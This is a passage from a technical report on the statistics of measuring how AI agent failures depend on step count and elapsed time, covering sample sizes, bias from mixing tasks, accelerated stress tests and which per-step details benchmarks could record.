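A positive contrast means steps do more harm in longer runs, as they might when an agent acts on old information. Such interactions are hard to detect. In the interacting model described earlier, the risk per step grows by 0.0001 each minute. If the steps are evenly spaced, the contrast is only 0.06, and an experiment would need about 7,400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A nonsignificant contrast from a few hundred runs is weak evidence that the effects of steps and time are additive.

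Differences between tasks can also create a false interaction. Suppose half the tasks have a fifth of the average hazard and the other half have 1.8 times the average, with steps and time adding exactly within every task. Pooling the tasks makes the 30 extra steps seem to add 0.095 in 20 minutes but only 0.074 in an hour, because many of the hard tasks have already failed in the longer runs and the extra steps cause fewer new failures. The bias is downward here because the tasks with a high step risk also have a high time risk, and it could hide a real positive interaction. If half the tasks were mainly sensitive to steps and the other half to time, pooling would bias the contrast upward and could make an interaction appear where none exists.

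Comparing the four versions within each task avoids both biases, because the contrast is zero for each task on its own, whatever its step risk and time risk. But the analyst can't calculate a logarithm for every task, since a task that fails in all eight runs would give an infinite value. Fitting one model to all the runs, with a separate step risk and time risk for each task, works better.

### How many runs it takes

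Detecting an effect of time is much easier than detecting an interaction. Suppose the experimenter uses only the two 60-step versions, which succeed 49% of the time in 60 minutes and 67% in 20 minutes. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent runs in each arm is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

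where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. This gives about 110 runs per arm. The table shows the cost when both risks are lower.

| Risk per step and per minute | Success in 60 minutes | Success in 20 minutes | Runs per arm | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.008 | 49% | 67% | 110 | 150 hours |
| Ten times lower | 93.1% | 96.1% | 880 | 1,200 hours |
| A hundred times lower | 99.3% | 99.6% | 8,600 | 11,500 hours |

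Each experiment needs about 95 failures in total, so an agent that fails half as often needs roughly twice as many runs.

Differences between tasks further increase the number of runs needed. With the mix of easy and hard tasks described above, the experiment needs about 195 runs per arm if each arm gets its own random tasks, or about 140 if both arms get the same tasks. Running a few tasks many times would make the result precise for those tasks, but not for the agent's work in general.

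A longer wait can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. With risks ten times lower, comparing 20 minutes with one hour takes 880 runs per arm, while comparing 20 minutes with four hours takes about 65. Total running time falls from about 1,200 hours to about 280, even though the slow runs last four times as long. However, the longer comparison measures the average risk over four hours, which would overstate the risk in the first hour if most of the harm came later.

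### Making failures happen sooner

Reliability engineers have the same difficulty with products that seldom fail. In an accelerated life test, they run a product at a higher temperature, voltage or load so that it fails sooner, then extrapolate to normal use. A step-stress test starts at low stress and then raises it. *A semiparametric step-stress competing risk model* (Prakash, Samanta and colleagues) adapts this method to products with two causes of failure, estimating a separate hazard for each cause before and after the stress increases. If the hazards are constant within an interval, each estimate is the number of failures from that cause in the interval divided by the total time at risk in it.

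For an agent, the stress could be the rate at which colleagues edit its files. At the earlier example's rate of one edit every eight hours, 12% of one-hour waits leave the agent with an outdated file, compared with 86% at two edits an hour. If each edit does equal harm at both rates, the experimenter can divide the hazard measured at the higher rate by 16 to estimate the hazard in normal use.

The extrapolation can mislead because agents may adapt to the stress. An agent that keeps finding changed files might start rereading them before every save, which would make it look safer than it is when edits are rare. Higher stress can also produce failures that normal use would not. Flooding a server with requests might age it faster, but it might also make the server drop requests.

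Raising the risk of failure from one cause makes the other harder to measure. If the time risk rises tenfold, from 0.008 to 0.08 per minute, only 5% of failures at one step a minute are step-driven, so the experiment provides little information about the step risk. Prakash and colleagues also assume that the two causes are independent, which failure records can't confirm.

Raising the stress partway through a run adds another bias, because the runs that survive the first part tend to be on easier tasks. With the same mix of tasks as before, a first part of 60 steps in 20 minutes would reduce the share of hard tasks from half to about 35%. The average hazard afterward would look about 25% too low. Damage can also carry over, since a file that went out of date before the change stays out of date after it. Randomly assigning each run to one constant stress level avoids both problems.

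Testing several stress levels is better than testing one extreme level because it shows whether failures rise in proportion to the stress. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* used six fault rates from 0 to 0.5 and treated the top two as a separate high-stress range. For a time-driven cause, the lowest level should match normal use.

### What benchmarks should record

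Even benchmarks that don't vary steps or time could provide much better evidence if they published a few more details of each run.

| Record | What it allows an analyst to do |
|---|---|
| Step index | Count the steps before a failure |
| Time stamps | Measure the elapsed time before a failure, the pace and any waits |
| Token count at each step | Separate context length from the number of steps |
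| Checkpoint results | Find when the run first went wrong |
| Reset events for the context, software, login and memory | Measure time since the relevant reset |
| Reason for stopping | Separate failures from completions, step limits and timeouts |
| Model version | Detect updates |

Pan and colleagues distinguish the time a model takes to respond from the age of its information when the action takes effect, which can be longer if the action has to wait. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model read the board, but the snake had moved by the time the turn took effect, and the turn killed it. Recording three time stamps per step, rather than one, would capture both measures: when the agent read its information, when the model replied and when the action took effect.

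The log should also show whether the information had changed in the meantime. For agents that work from screenshots, *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) counts a step as stale if the screen changed significantly between the last screenshot and the action. An agent that edits files could record the version it read and the version it overwrote.

Waits also need a label, because an analyst could otherwise mistake a wait the agent chose for one imposed by a slow server. *AgentTime* (2026), which asks agents to work for a set length of time, separately records cases where an agent sleeps until the time is up.

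Seyedghorban and colleagues' tracing tool can store a short digital fingerprint of the text sent to the model. In a full-freeze experiment, matching fingerprints before and after the wait would confirm that the text had not changed.
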